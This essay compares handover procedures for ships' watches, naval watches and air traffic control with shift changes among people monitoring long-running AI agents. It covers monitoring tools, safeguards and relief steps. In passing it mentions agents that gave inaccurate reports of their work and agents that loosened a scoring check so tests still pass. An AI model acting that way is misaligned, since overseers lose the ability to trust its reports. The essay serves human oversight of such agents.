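# Handing over the monitoring of long-running AI agents: what watch relief at sea teaches and where the comparison fails

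## What is being handed over: a ship's watch and a running AI agent

Ships run around the clock, so seafarers work in shifts called watches. A watch is a fixed period during which named people are responsible for the ship, and the word also refers to those people. At the end of the period, the outgoing watch briefs the incoming one and gives way to it. This whole process is the handover, and the moment when responsibility passes is the relief.

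AI agents have begun to create a similar need. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, rather than only answering or asking permission at each step. Some now work for days or weeks. A long-running agent is one whose task outlasts a single monitoring shift, so the people who monitor it have to relieve one another while it runs.

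### The people on a ship

*Standards regarding watchkeeping*, a chapter in the 2010 revision of the STCW Code on seafarers' training and duties, sets out the international rules for merchant ships. The master, or captain, has command and must ensure that the watches are adequate. During each watch, an officer of the watch represents the master and has primary responsibility for navigating safely and avoiding collision. That officer follows the master's standing orders, which are written instructions that apply to every watch, and must call the master at once if visibility worsens, the steering gear breaks down, other ships' movements cause concern, or the officer is in any doubt. The officer may not leave the bridge, where people steer and navigate the ship, until properly relieved.

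A lookout watches and listens, and has no other job. The person steering does not count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear view all round. In daylight the officer may be the only lookout if conditions clearly allow it and help can reach the bridge immediately.

The engineering watch looks after the engines and other machinery, under an engineer who represents the chief engineer much as the officer of the watch represents the master. On ships with the right equipment, the engine room, unlike the bridge, may be empty for periods while the machinery runs, with alarms on the bridge and a duty engineer on call. An engineering watch is by definition a period of responsibility in which the officer's physical presence in the machinery spaces "may or may not be required".

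Nobody may leave the bridge unattended in that way, partly because a collision can be only minutes away. A ship at 15 knots covers a nautical mile every four minutes, so two such ships heading straight for each other from six miles apart meet in twelve minutes. An ordinary autopilot holds a course but cannot detect what lies on it. A ship at anchor also needs a watch because it can drag, and even a ship safely moored in port keeps one. Under the Code, each watchkeeper ordinarily gets at least 77 hours of rest in any seven days, which leaves at most 91 of the 168 hours for work. One officer therefore cannot cover a week, and two could do so only by standing watch for 84 hours each and doing almost no other work.

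### An agent that runs for days

An agent is built around a language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model into an agent by running a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history so far, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. This loop may repeat thousands of times. A model can read only so much text at once, so the harness eventually has to replace a long history with a shorter summary, a step engineers call context compaction.

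An agent acts through tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Its credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) determine which systems those tools can open. An agent may also have helper agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well with helpers they treat like tools, sending a prompt and getting back a result, but struggle to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. This matters to a monitoring team because a helper used as a tool is finished when it returns its result, while a peer may still be working three shifts later.

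Two mathematical projects from 2026 show how long such runs have become. Both translated existing proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The first was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the run in the early hours of 7 August. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved the last statement at 10 pm on 17 August. A small team started the run, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the human mathematical input came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who gave occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The timeline in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, also from Anthropic, shows that work continued through the nights. At 2:48 am on the third day, for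 example, an agent confirmed a mistake that another agent had pointed out and dropped its planned route.

The second project was larger. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 24 days of work on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

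In eight-hour shifts, eleven days would take 33 shifts and 32 handovers, and 24 days would take 72 shifts and 71 handovers. Formal proof is relatively safe to leave to unattended agents, though, because the proof checker rejects wrong steps whether or not anyone is watching. An agent with credentials to send payments or edit customer records usually has no check that reliable. So although the two projects are good evidence of how long agents can run, they are weak evidence of how much human attention such runs need.

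The agent is also not quite the same at the end of a shift as it was at the start. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) reports that the longest single run in a Tsinghua University team's work on the same classification lasted 9.17 days and went through several hundred compressions of information. Even two hundred would average one every 66 minutes, or about seven in an eight-hour shift.

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered the agents, though they started with 47 lemmas from the first run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the run in enough detail to list what an incoming team takes charge of.

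| Part of the state | In plain words | In the 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which normally stays the same throughout a run | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Instructions | The goal, the rules and the agent's role | 60 statements to prove, and a role as lead or helper |
| Context | The working history that the model reads at each step, or the summary that has replaced it | A separate one for each agent |
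| Memory and files | Notes and work that outlast the context | Lean files and plans in a code repository, tasks and notes in a shared database |
| Tools and credentials | What the agent can do and which systems it can open | A command line and a file editor, no internet, a gateway to the repository and database |
| Helpers | Other agents that work on its behalf | 999 under one lead |
| Open work | Anything under way, promised, scheduled or waiting for an answer | Tasks that agents had claimed, proofs not yet through the grader |

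The last row and any unsettled doubts make up the open-task state, the part most easily lost when people change over. Agents lose it too. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a shared graph of which statements had proofs and which were ready for work. An agent can also rewrite several of these parts itself, such as its notes or its helpers, and such a self-change may come at any point in a shift.

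### What a monitoring team does

A monitoring team consists of people and their software. The team watches agents during a shift and can question, restrict or stop them. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery, split the supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues use his scheme. Planning and teaching happen before the run starts and are mostly done by whoever owns it, just as a ship's master gives standing orders before the watch. A shift is nearly all monitoring, the function people perform worst over time because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies.

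An eight-hour shift on the 1,000-agent run would have covered 8,000 agent-hours of activity, so nobody on the team reads everything. Software screens the activity first, and people see a small fraction of what it flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines figures that Anthropic published about its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A person who receives an alert has to decide quickly whether it is a false alarm and, if it is not, pause the activity. This arrangement is much closer to a ship's unattended engine room, with alarms and an engineer on call, than to a bridge with a lookout.

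Interventions can take hours. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. With eight-hour shifts, a case of that length starting at a random time would have a 31% chance of running across a relief (2.5 divided by 8).

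A supervisor's decisions are often less drastic than stopping a run. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives an example from a recorded session in which an agent working on a software library tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later the agent reported that some setup was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained it. After the first mistake, a supervisor could take control, check the agent's later statements more closely, or let it continue, and none of these is obviously right. The second mistake is worse for a handover, because an incoming supervisor who trusted the agent's report would start the shift believing that the setup was missing.

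### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers call the picture a supervisor needs "situation awareness". In Mica Endsley's 1995 account, it has three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. An officer of the watch notices a light, understands from its steady bearing that another ship is on a collision course, and foresees how soon the two will meet. The duty to call the master also covers the third level. The officer must call if land or a navigation mark does not appear by the expected time, and can notice this only by having predicted when it should appear.

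Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, apply the three levels to long-running agents. They attribute the difficulty to the volume of activity and to evidence being scattered across messages, tool results and files. In some of their test cases, a change alters what a program does, but every existing test still passes. For example, an agent might replace exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning when it scores answers, so that the score looks normal but measures something else.

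On the seventh day of the Fermat run, the count of proved theorems in the final proof's tree went down. Anyone watching the count would have noticed the drop, but to understand it they had to know that the agents had rewired the tree and lost no work. Forecasts went out of date within hours. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan estimated that the rest of one major theorem would take "1–3 weeks". By mid-afternoon the estimate was "days to ≈a week", and at 9:40 that evening the last part was done. A team that took over that morning with the plan's estimate would have been wrong by evening, even though the people who briefed it had done nothing wrong. Dashboards help mainly with the first level. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a public map of Axiom's project that shows which lines of work are active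 and which are idle, but a viewer still has to find out why a line is idle.

People who only watch a system also lose situation awareness. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises the older research on automation: operators in monitoring roles detect failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to reconstruct the state of the system before they can step in. An incoming team is in a worse position because it has been asleep or at home, and has only what the outgoing team passes on and what it can check for itself. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applied the same concept to shipping, using Endsley's levels of situation awareness to study operators who supervised a partly automated vessel from a remote centre, in the interval between an alert and their taking over. The study had only five sessions, so it can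 suggest what such operators need but cannot measure it.

### Two meanings of "handoff"

In AI governance, "handoff" also has another meaning. Pistillo and colleagues use it for the process by which AI companies pass their own research work to AI agents, first the execution, then the review, and finally the decisions, until no human remains in the loop. A watch handover instead transfers responsibility for monitoring an agent from one group of people to another, and the agent's role stays the same. The two can affect each other, because a company that has given most of its review to software has fewer people with monitoring duties to hand over. But good shift changes don't prevent a company from delegating too much to AI agents.

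Handing over a ship under way and handing over a long-running agent appear to involve the same problem. The work does not stop, but the people responsible for it must change, and their replacements have to know enough to take charge. Seafarers follow a written procedure for briefing, checking and relief. It is unclear how much of that procedure still works for an agent that can alter its own memory, instructions, helpers and plans during the briefing.

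## The relief of the watch at sea, step by step

Section A-VIII/2 of the STCW Code sets out the rules for relieving the watch on merchant ships, with separate paragraphs for the bridge and the engine room. The Code seldom gives a reason for a rule, but the failure the rule prevents is usually easy to work out.

### Taking over the bridge

The procedure begins with a restriction on the outgoing officer, who under *Standards regarding watchkeeping* may not hand over to anyone there is reason to think incapable of keeping the watch effectively. The officer must tell the master instead. The outgoing officer is tired and wants to go to bed, and the relieving officer may be a friend, so a smell of drink would be easy to overlook. Telling the master also spares the two officers from having to settle the matter between themselves.

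The relieving officer must likewise make sure that everyone on the new watch is fully capable of their work. The Code specifically mentions night vision. Eyes can take half an hour to adapt after a lit cabin, and until then an officer may miss the dim light of a small boat. Relieving officers may not take over until their own eyes have adjusted, even if they feel ready. A reviewer who takes over monitoring AI agents may also feel rested and alert but miss problems, because they haven't noticed that a login has expired or that alerts still go to the previous shift's phones.

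Relieving officers must then "personally satisfy themselves" on several points, so hearing the outgoing officer's account is not enough. They establish the ship's position and confirm its intended track, course and speed. At 15 knots, a position that is 20 minutes old is five miles wrong. They read the master's standing orders and any special instructions, since the master may have asked to be called before the ship rounds a particular headland. They also check the tides, currents, weather and visibility, and work out how these affect the ship. A current of one knot across the track pushes a ship four miles sideways in a four-hour watch if nobody corrects for it.

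Relieving officers find out which navigational and safety equipment is working, including equipment they may need only later in the watch. Otherwise they might discover a radar fault only after fog has set in. If the bridge controls the main engines directly, they must know the procedure for manoeuvring with them, because an emergency is a bad time to learn it. They also need to know the errors of the compasses, which they cannot detect at a glance. An uncorrected error of two degrees puts a ship about two miles off its track after 60 miles, the distance it covers in a four-hour watch at 15 knots.

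Relieving officers also note the ships in sight "or known to be in the vicinity". The second group includes a ship that the outgoing officer saw pass behind an island, where the new officer can't see it. They also consider the hazards they expect to meet and how much water the ship will have under its keel. The Code names several effects that make a ship sit deeper than its normal draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. A ship drawing 10 metres sinks about 25 centimetres deeper when it passes from the sea into fresh water, which is less dense. If a ship 30 metres wide leans over by two degrees, one side drops by about half a metre. Speed in shallow water also pulls a ship down, an effect called squat. An officer who only subtracts the normal draught from the depth on the chart will overestimate how much water is under the keel.

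If the ship is avoiding a hazard, the handover waits until the danger has been avoided. The officer on watch must stay on the bridge until properly relieved, so there is no gap if the next officer oversleeps. If the master comes to the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand that this has happened. Without this rule, the master might suggest a change of course, the officer might assume the master had taken over, and each might leave the next decision to the other.

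The incoming officer does nearly all the work of gathering information. The paragraphs on taking over the bridge at sea do not oblige the outgoing officer to give a briefing. In port, the outgoing officer of the deck watch must tell the relieving officer about the moorings, the work to be done on board, how many crew must stay on board and whether anyone else is there, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), which reprints this part of the Code. The difference makes some sense, because an officer on the bridge can see much of what matters through the windows and on the instruments, but nobody can tell from the deck how many people are below. A team taking over an agent is in a similar position to the relieving officer in port, because it cannot see what the agent has promised a customer unless someone mentions it or the team knows where to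 look.

### Taking over the engine room

The rules on fitness are slightly looser in the engine room. The outgoing engineer must refuse to hand over if there is reason to believe that the relieving engineer is "obviously not capable", and the new watch need only be "apparently" capable. The Code gives no reason for the softer wording. For an agent that can send payments, the stricter bridge standard seems better, because an unfounded objection requires little more than a phone call to the person who owns the run.

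The relieving engineer then has to check 13 items. The table combines the three that concern tanks and waste, and adds the closest match for an agent.

| What the relieving engineer checks | Failure it prevents | Closest match for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The chief engineer's standing orders and special instructions | Breaking a limit that applies to this machinery or this day | The standing orders of the run's owner |
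| All work in progress, who is doing it and its hazards | Starting a machine while someone has it open | Which agents, helpers and people are changing what |
| Fuel, water, bilges and waste, with any rules on disposal | Running out of fuel, flooding or polluting the sea | Money, computing time and storage left |
| The condition and mode of the main and auxiliary systems | Expecting a response that the machinery cannot give in its present mode | Whether each agent is running, paused or waiting |
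| The condition of the monitoring consoles, and which equipment is on manual | Trusting a dead gauge, or leaving a manual control unattended | Which software monitors work, and which actions need a person's approval |
| The condition and mode of automatic boiler controls | Relying on a safety device that someone has switched off | Spending caps, blocked actions and automatic stops |
| Problems from weather, ice, or contaminated or shallow water | Being surprised by trouble that starts outside the ship | Outages and changes in the outside systems that the agent uses |
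| Special modes forced by faults | Mistaking a workaround for an error and undoing it | Temporary restrictions and substitute tools |
| Reports from the ratings (crew who are not officers) | Losing something that only one crew member saw | Reports from helper agents and junior reviewers |
| The availability of fire-fighting equipment | Finding it missing during a fire | Working ways to stop the agent and cancel its credentials |
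| How complete the log is | Taking an unfinished log for a quiet watch | Whether the team's notes and the activity records are up to date |

Several of these items concern the mode a system is in, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the sensor on an automatic controller for the cooling water temperature becomes unreliable, so an engineer switches the controller to manual and adjusts the valve by hand every quarter of an hour. A relieving engineer who thinks the controller is still automatic will leave the valve alone, and the engine will slowly overheat even though every machine is working as set. A bypassed flame safeguard on the boiler is a worse risk. The safeguard shuts off the fuel when the flame goes out, so if an engineer has bypassed it for a test, the next watch has to know that unburnt fuel could collect and explode.

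Agents have modes too. An agent that normally needs a person's approval before it deletes a file may have had blanket approval since lunchtime, because the outgoing team got tired of approving 200 harmless requests. Its behaviour may look the same in either mode until it deletes something important.

Before going off duty, the outgoing engineer must also make sure that the log contains everything that happened to the main and auxiliary machinery during the watch. The rule, as the Australian Maritime Safety Authority reprints it, requires a maintenance record to name the equipment, the people involved, the safety steps and who took each step. Unusually, the Code gives a reason, which is that the record is "for the benefit of relieving officers". Without the record, the next watch might see an idle pump and start it, not knowing that an engineer had closed the valves and cut the power so that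 a fitter could open it.

The same thing could happen with an agent. An outgoing team removes the agent's permission to write to a database while a colleague repairs damaged records. The agent starts reporting errors, and an incoming team that doesn't know about the repair restores the permission to make the errors stop. A note that the agent "cannot write to the database" would not prevent this, and might encourage it. The outgoing team has to write down who removed the permission, why, and who may restore it.

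The record also includes machinery that is working badly or that the engineer expects to fail, along with any action already taken. Engineers then plan any remaining work. The record is more useful to the incoming watch than a bare list of faults because it shows which repairs someone has already tried.

### Why the engine-room list is closer to monitoring an agent

Five of the nine items on the main bridge checklist concern where the ship is and what is around or beneath it. Only one of the engine room's 13 items, on weather, ice and water, is about the surroundings. The rest are about the machinery, the people working on it and the records they keep. An agent monitoring team is in much the same position as the engineer. It can't see the system directly, so it relies on instruments, logs and reports. Several jobs are going on at once, some of them done by helpers, and a safeguard may be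 off for a good reason that nobody has written down.

Still, the bridge list requires thinking ahead about the dangers of the coming watch and knowing the error of the compass, both of which the engine-room list mostly omits. For an agent, the dangers might include a large payment due at 3 am or a credential that expires an hour later. Software monitors have errors too, and an incoming team needs to know them. If a monitor misses one harmful action in ten, a shift with no alerts is good news but doesn't prove that nothing harmful happened. If it has been flagging every routine backup since Tuesday, a team that doesn't know this will waste time investigating backups.

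Scale is a bigger difficulty. The relieving engineer must know about "all work being performed" on the machinery, which is reasonable when two people are working on a pump. Spending ten seconds on each of the 1,000 agents in the Fermat run would take more than two and three-quarter hours, and by then much of what the team had learned would be out of date. At that scale, a monitoring team can follow the rule only by grouping the work. For example, it could check every agent that can do something irreversible individually and rely on summaries and samples for the rest.

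The engine-room list also depends on things staying as the engineer finds them. A valve found shut will normally still be shut when the watch changes, but an agent can start a new helper or rewrite its own notes just after the incoming team has checked.

### The review of the Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for shipping, is revising the whole STCW Code but has not yet changed any of these paragraphs. According to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, the first phase ended in February 2025 with a list of more than 400 gaps. IMO's safety committee will consider a revised text for approval in 2029 or 2030, and adoption will come later. The detailed work began with two other chapters, on the training of deck officers and engineers. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* shows that the February 2026 session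 kept to those chapters and put off proposals on other subjects.

IMO's *Comprehensive Review of the 1978 STCW Convention and Code* (2025) lists gaps that give some idea of what may change. Of these, 28 concern the chapter on watchkeeping, but only two of the 28 name an item on a handover list. Closing one would add other kinds of compass to the bridge list, and closing the other would add the main engine's lubricating oil to the tanks that a relieving engineer checks.

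A broader complaint, that the watchkeeping rules are "rather detailed and prescriptive" and leave too little room for automation and other new technology, could matter more. If member states act on it, the lists might become shorter and more general. That would suit shipowners who want to try new equipment, but it could also remove the detail that makes the lists useful to a tired officer. Closing another gap would instead add a requirement that watchkeepers understand the limitations of their equipment as well as how it works. That would be a good rule to copy early for anyone who relies on software to watch an agent.

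### The US Navy's sequence

The STCW paragraphs specify what a relieving officer must know, but they don't give a full order of events or any words for the relief. The U.S. Navy's *Standard Organization and Regulations* manual (2012) gives both and is still the current edition. All Hands, the Navy's magazine, lists it with one later change, and the Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Standard Organization Code Policy* (2026) cites it. Separate manuals cover submarines and the engineering officer's relief on nuclear-powered ships.

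Unlike the Code, the manual explains that relief needs so much care because a crew is significantly worse at dealing with damage, breakdowns and tactical decisions while the watch is changing. The procedure is as follows.

1. The incoming person inspects the spaces and equipment that the captain has specified. A leak or a strange noise may be obvious on the spot even if nobody has written it down.
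2. The incoming person reads back through the logs, which catches slow changes and anything that the outgoing person has forgotten or never knew.
3. The watch supervisor gives permission for the relief. Two people therefore cannot swap places privately and leave the supervisor with the wrong name.
4. The incoming person reports, "Ready to relieve." The outgoing person is still in charge, so nobody can mistake turning up for taking over.
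5. The outgoing person reports on the state of the watch, which tells the incoming person what to look for on the tour.
6. The incoming person tours the watch station and can see whether the report was right.
7. The outgoing person completes the briefing and answers questions. The briefing includes orders that nobody has carried out yet and operations that are about to start, neither of which may be visible on a tour.
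8. Once fully satisfied, the incoming person says, "I relieve you." Responsibility passes at this point.
9. The outgoing person replies, "I stand relieved." If the reply does not come, the incoming person knows that the other may not have heard.
10. The new person on watch reports the relief to the supervisor who gave permission, so that the supervisor knows whom to call.
11. The outgoing person completes and signs the log before leaving the station, while the events are still fresh and there is someone there to ask about them.

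The tour sensibly comes between two conversations. The first alerts the incoming person to things they might otherwise miss, such as an important valve, and the second lets them ask about what they found on the tour. A monitoring team can do the same by giving the incoming people a short summary, letting them look at the live system for themselves, and then holding the full briefing.

The incoming person examines equipment readings and written remarks going back to their own last watch, not just those from the watch that is ending. After a break in the normal rotation, they read the remarks for the previous three watches. Any unusual variation in the readings must be discussed and resolved before the relief. A bearing that warms by two degrees every watch looks normal during any single watch, but the readings over three watches show a rise of six degrees.

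With three teams on eight-hour shifts, each team would have 16 hours to catch up on. The Navy's division between readings and remarks is useful here because people can look at a few graphs covering 16 hours, such as money spent or the share of actions that failed, and read every note their colleagues wrote. They cannot read every agent's history, and if a procedure required it, they would only learn to sign for work they had not done.

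The incoming person speaks the words that transfer responsibility, so the outgoing person can't hand over the watch just by announcing that the shift is over and leaving a folder on the desk. An email headed "Handover notes, all yours" does roughly that, since its sender doesn't know whether anyone has read it. Two short messages in a shared channel, with the same meaning as the Navy's two sentences, would fix the problem.

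Incoming personnel must also refuse to relieve the officer on watch if any situation justifies it, until the commanding officer or another competent authority has been told and has given guidance. The U.S. Navy lists both this rule and the duty to stay at one's post until relieved among its general orders, and breaking either can lead to charges under military law. The steps of the relief are not general orders, and the manual leaves lapses in them to disciplinary or administrative correction. Most companies would not want to punish a reviewer for either kind of breach. But they need to make clear that refusing a bad handover is part of the job, because otherwise colleagues will see the person who refuses only as someone making them stay late.

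Both watches are responsible for making sure the incoming watch knows about every unusual condition. This goes further than the STCW rules for the bridge, where the incoming officer has to find things out. It is a better model for agents because the two teams can miss different things. The outgoing team may leave out a fault it stopped noticing during the night, and the incoming team cannot ask about something it has never heard of.

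Two key people in the same area are not allowed to hand over at the same time, so someone who knows the full situation is always there if something breaks. Ordinary members of the watch hand over before their supervisors do. A monitoring team of four could follow the same rule with almost no extra effort by replacing the reviewers first and the shift lead last. If all four leave at the same time, everyone monitoring the agents will have known about them for only a few minutes.

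Finally, nobody may erase anything in the ship's official logs. The commanding officer can order a change, but the person responsible for the entry can refuse if they believe the change is wrong. The commanding officer must then add the remarks separately and sign them. A monitoring team often keeps its notes in a shared document that anyone can edit, so a worried colleague can make the 2 am entry look better after trouble at 5 am. The team can guard against this with software that keeps every earlier version and records who made each change.

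## Choosing when relief happens and how long the teams overlap

The U.S. Navy's eleven steps set the order of a relief but not its start time. On most merchant ships, the watch changes every four hours, starting at midnight. *The effect of circadian rhythms on shipping accidents* (Vinagre-Ríos, Pérez-Canosa and Iglesias-Baniela, 2021) describes the usual system, in which three deck officers each stand two four-hour watches a day, with eight hours off after each. The officer who stands watch from midnight to 4 a.m. also has the watch from noon to 4 p.m. *Standards regarding watchkeeping* requires the schedule to be posted where the crew can easily see it, in a standard format, in the ship's working language and in English.

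Relief at sea normally happens at set times, but two rules described earlier can override the schedule. Paragraph 19 of the Code covers unfit relieving officers, and paragraph 23 covers relief during a manoeuvre or other action to avoid a hazard.

Suppose an officer is turning to pass behind a crossing ship at 3:55 am. The officer has watched that ship for 20 minutes and knows that it slowed down at 3:40. The relieving officer sees only a light and a turning bow, and might end the turn too early. If they delay the handover until 4:05, when the other ship is clear, the officer going off watch loses five minutes of sleep.

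Under paragraph 23, an officer can't put off the relief just because they are busy or halfway through some paperwork. The rule works partly because avoiding a ship seldom takes long. The paragraphs on taking over the engine room contain no such rule. The Code doesn't explain the difference, but an engine repair can last for days, and nobody could stay on watch until it was finished.

The navigational rules also set no length for the overlap, so custom determines it. *Relieving the QMOW* is a set of U.S. Navy instructions for the quartermaster of the watch, who assists the officer in charge on the bridge. Under these instructions, the relief arrives 30 minutes before the hour and takes over 15 minutes before it. In the 15 minutes between, the relief inspects, reads the logs and talks to the people on watch. The relief should also personally sight every navigation mark that the ship is using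 to fix its position. The instructions describe a late relief as unprofessional and aggravating. The relief is expected to get much more information when the ship is sailing in company with others.

### What fixed hours achieve

Fixed hours limit fatigue without relying on anyone to admit being tired. The Code requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24, in no more than two periods, one of which must last at least six hours. The usual four-hour watches easily meet this rule because they leave 16 hours off. Many coastal ships instead have two officers alternate every six hours, which saves the owner money and gives each officer two six-hour periods off. An exact six-on, six-off schedule has no room for an overlap, because if the officers arrive 15 minutes early for each watch and that time counts as work, neither rest period lasts six hours and the ship breaks the rule.

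Fixed hours also let people prepare. A relieving officer who knows the watch starts at four can get up at half past three and let their eyes adjust to the dark. Fixed hours also prevent bargaining. Without a set time, the person on duty has to ask for relief, and a junior colleague may put off asking. Air traffic control has another way to avoid this. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a working controller describes a supervisor who sends each arriving controller to relieve whoever has been on position longest.

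*Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007) describes an unplanned relief in Canada that went wrong. An air traffic controller needed an immediate break after 45 minutes on duty, so a colleague cut his own break short to take over. The first controller gave a short briefing and left the room without mentioning that two aircraft were in conflict. The aircraft then came closer together than the rules allow. A schedule can make this kind of relief rare, though it can't stop people from falling ill.

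Watches change at fixed hours regardless of traffic, so a change may come just as the ship enters a crowded strait. Paragraph 23 helps only if someone is already taking action to avoid a hazard.

### Fatigue and the time of day

Vinagre-Ríos and colleagues sorted 1,163 collisions by local time into the six four-hour watches. If the time of day made no difference, each watch would have had about 194. The two watches between midnight and 8 am had significantly more than their share, and the three between 8 am and 8 pm had fewer. Collisions at night also tended to be more serious. The researchers left out groundings because a ship may run aground hours after the mistake that caused it, possibly during someone else's watch.

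The study attributes the pattern to officers being less alert at night. That is plausible, but the study dismisses other explanations too quickly, since darkness also makes other ships harder to see and judge. Better officers working by day can't explain the difference, because on a ship with the usual watches the same officer works from midnight to four and from noon to four.

Some of the danger comes from the bridge itself, which has to be dark so that lookouts can see faint lights, and dim light makes tired people sleepier. A monitoring team works at screens and can turn the lights on. Unlike a ship's crew, it can also put its three shifts in three parts of the world, so that each works during its own day. The teams would then have to hand over by video to people they may never have met, but that seems worth it to avoid working between midnight and eight.

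The U.S. Navy changed its watch schedules after collisions involving the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain killed 17 sailors in 2017. Fatigue contributed to both collisions. According to Task & Purpose's *The Navy has a new plan to help sailors sleep better*, the Navy issued guidance that year and later a fuller instruction, under which sailors stand watch and sleep at the same times every day. Ships can use four groups that each work three hours on and nine off, or three groups that each work four on and eight off. The instruction also requires ships to protect sailors' sleep, because a good watch schedule helps little if sailors are woken to clean the deck. Shawn VanDiver, a former sailor, doubted that this would work without enforcement, because staying up for 30 hours to repair equipment was part of the culture.

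An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its rota may show eight-hour shifts while the engineer who best understands the agent answers messages all night. The Code requires compensatory rest for on-call crew members whose sleep is disturbed by call-outs. The company should likewise count the calls its engineers receive and give them compensatory rest when calls disturb their sleep.

### The relief briefing in air traffic control

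Air traffic controllers relieve each other while traffic keeps moving, which makes their handovers similar to those in agent monitoring in one important way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides the process into four detailed steps.

1. The relieving controller reads the status displays, checks the equipment, listens to the radio and watches the traffic, then tells the outgoing controller that the briefing can begin.
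2. The outgoing controller explains the traffic and anything abnormal, and answers every question.
3. The relieving controller makes it clear that he or she has taken over, and the outgoing controller notes the time.
4. The outgoing controller goes back over the checklist and notes, points out anything missing, and watches to see whether the new controller needs help.

Neither controller may rush or let anyone else rush them, and both are equally responsible for a complete briefing. A later revision, listed in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, also requires controllers to keep the checklist displayed throughout.

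The sea procedure mostly lacks the fourth step. A newcomer who has misunderstood something may give no sign of it until they start to act, and by then a ship's outgoing officer may have gone to bed. In air traffic control, the outgoing controller, who is the one person able to spot the mistake, is supposed to still be in the room. Some air traffic services require the outgoing controller to stay for a specified period, according to *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*.

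In practice the outgoing controller often leaves too soon. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) reports that American controllers generally watch their replacements for less than 30 seconds. Fassert and Bezzina summarise a London study by NATS, the British air traffic service, in which a whole handover averaged 25 seconds. Controllers thought they needed about two minutes to "get the picture", but video recordings showed that most senior controllers took more than three. If the two countries are similar, the outgoing controller has usually left well before the new one fully understands the traffic. A checklist led incoming controllers to ask more questions and raised the average handover to 45 seconds, which is better but still far short of three minutes.

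An air traffic controller who had just taken over reported to the UK Airprox Board, which examines near misses, that he had cleared a Boeing 787 to climb from about 22,000 to 25,000 feet, across the path of another aircraft at 23,000. He realised his mistake almost at once and told both pilots to take avoiding action. He later felt that he had not taken a complete handover. If a colleague had still been sitting beside him, they might have caught the mistake as he gave the instruction.

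Bailey and colleagues looked for the same problem in 1,965 American cases in which aircraft came too close because of a controller's error. The first ten minutes on position had more errors than any later ten-minute period. This evidence against short overlaps is weaker than it looks, because every controller who takes over has a first ten minutes, and far fewer are still there for a ninth ten-minute period. More errors would fall in the early minutes even if the risk never changed. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no data on how long controllers normally stayed.

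Investigators blamed the relief briefing in 455 cases but recorded useful details in only 37. Within the first ten minutes, they recorded nine instances where the incoming controller failed to use information from the briefing, and five incomplete briefings. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a longer briefing isn't enough and that the incoming controller also needs time to think about what the information means.

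*Shift handover*, the UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance for British industry generally, divides a handover into three stages in which the outgoing people prepare, the two groups exchange information, and the incoming people cross-check as they take over. With a 30-minute overlap, the incoming monitoring team could look at the live system for ten minutes, talk with the outgoing team for ten, take over, and then work for ten while the outgoing team watches. The outgoing team would prepare its notes before the overlap begins. These times are only a starting point, but three minutes is unlikely to be enough for agents, because no single screen shows all their work the way a radar display shows the traffic around a ship.

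*The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* (2025), from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes another way to get an overlap. Two controllers often share a piece of airspace, with one planning ahead and the other talking to the pilots. The newcomer can replace the planner, who then takes over the radio already knowing the traffic. In a monitoring team, an incoming reviewer could start by checking finished work and move on to approving live actions an hour later. SKYbrary also warns against changing the division of airspace during a handover. For agents, that would mean not adjusting the alert settings or moving agents between reviewers at four o'clock, while everyone is trying to learn what is normal.

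### What counts as a manoeuvre for an agent

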